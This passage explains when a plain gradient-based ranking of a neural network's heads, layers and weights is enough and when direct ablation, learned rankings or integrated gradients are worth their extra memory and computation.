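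For a few hundred heads and layers, there is little reason to stop at a plain gradient ranking. Direct ablation is feasible at that scale, and Matryoshka Attribution gives much better results than the first-order estimate with about as many backward passes, though it needs a loss to train on and, for activations, suitable pairs of prompts.

Learning a ranking is less practical for individual weights than for heads or layers because it takes much more memory. Ranking eight billion weights requires eight billion scores, and Adam, a common training algorithm, stores two more numbers for each score. Arora and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, which does not need the extra numbers, worked about as well as Adam for heads and layers. For weights, they learn one score per row instead of one per weight.

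A plain gradient ranking is enough when the researcher only needs a shortlist of weights and will then measure their effects. It is also enough for predicting what a small training step will do. In compression, the researcher can judge the ranking by how well the smaller model performs, without claiming that any particular weight causes anything. For these uses, multiplying the gradient by the weight, or by the planned change to the weight, takes almost no extra computation. If the shortlist has to include redundant or saturated weights, it is worth running the additional passes for integrated gradients and checking a random sample of low-ranked weights.
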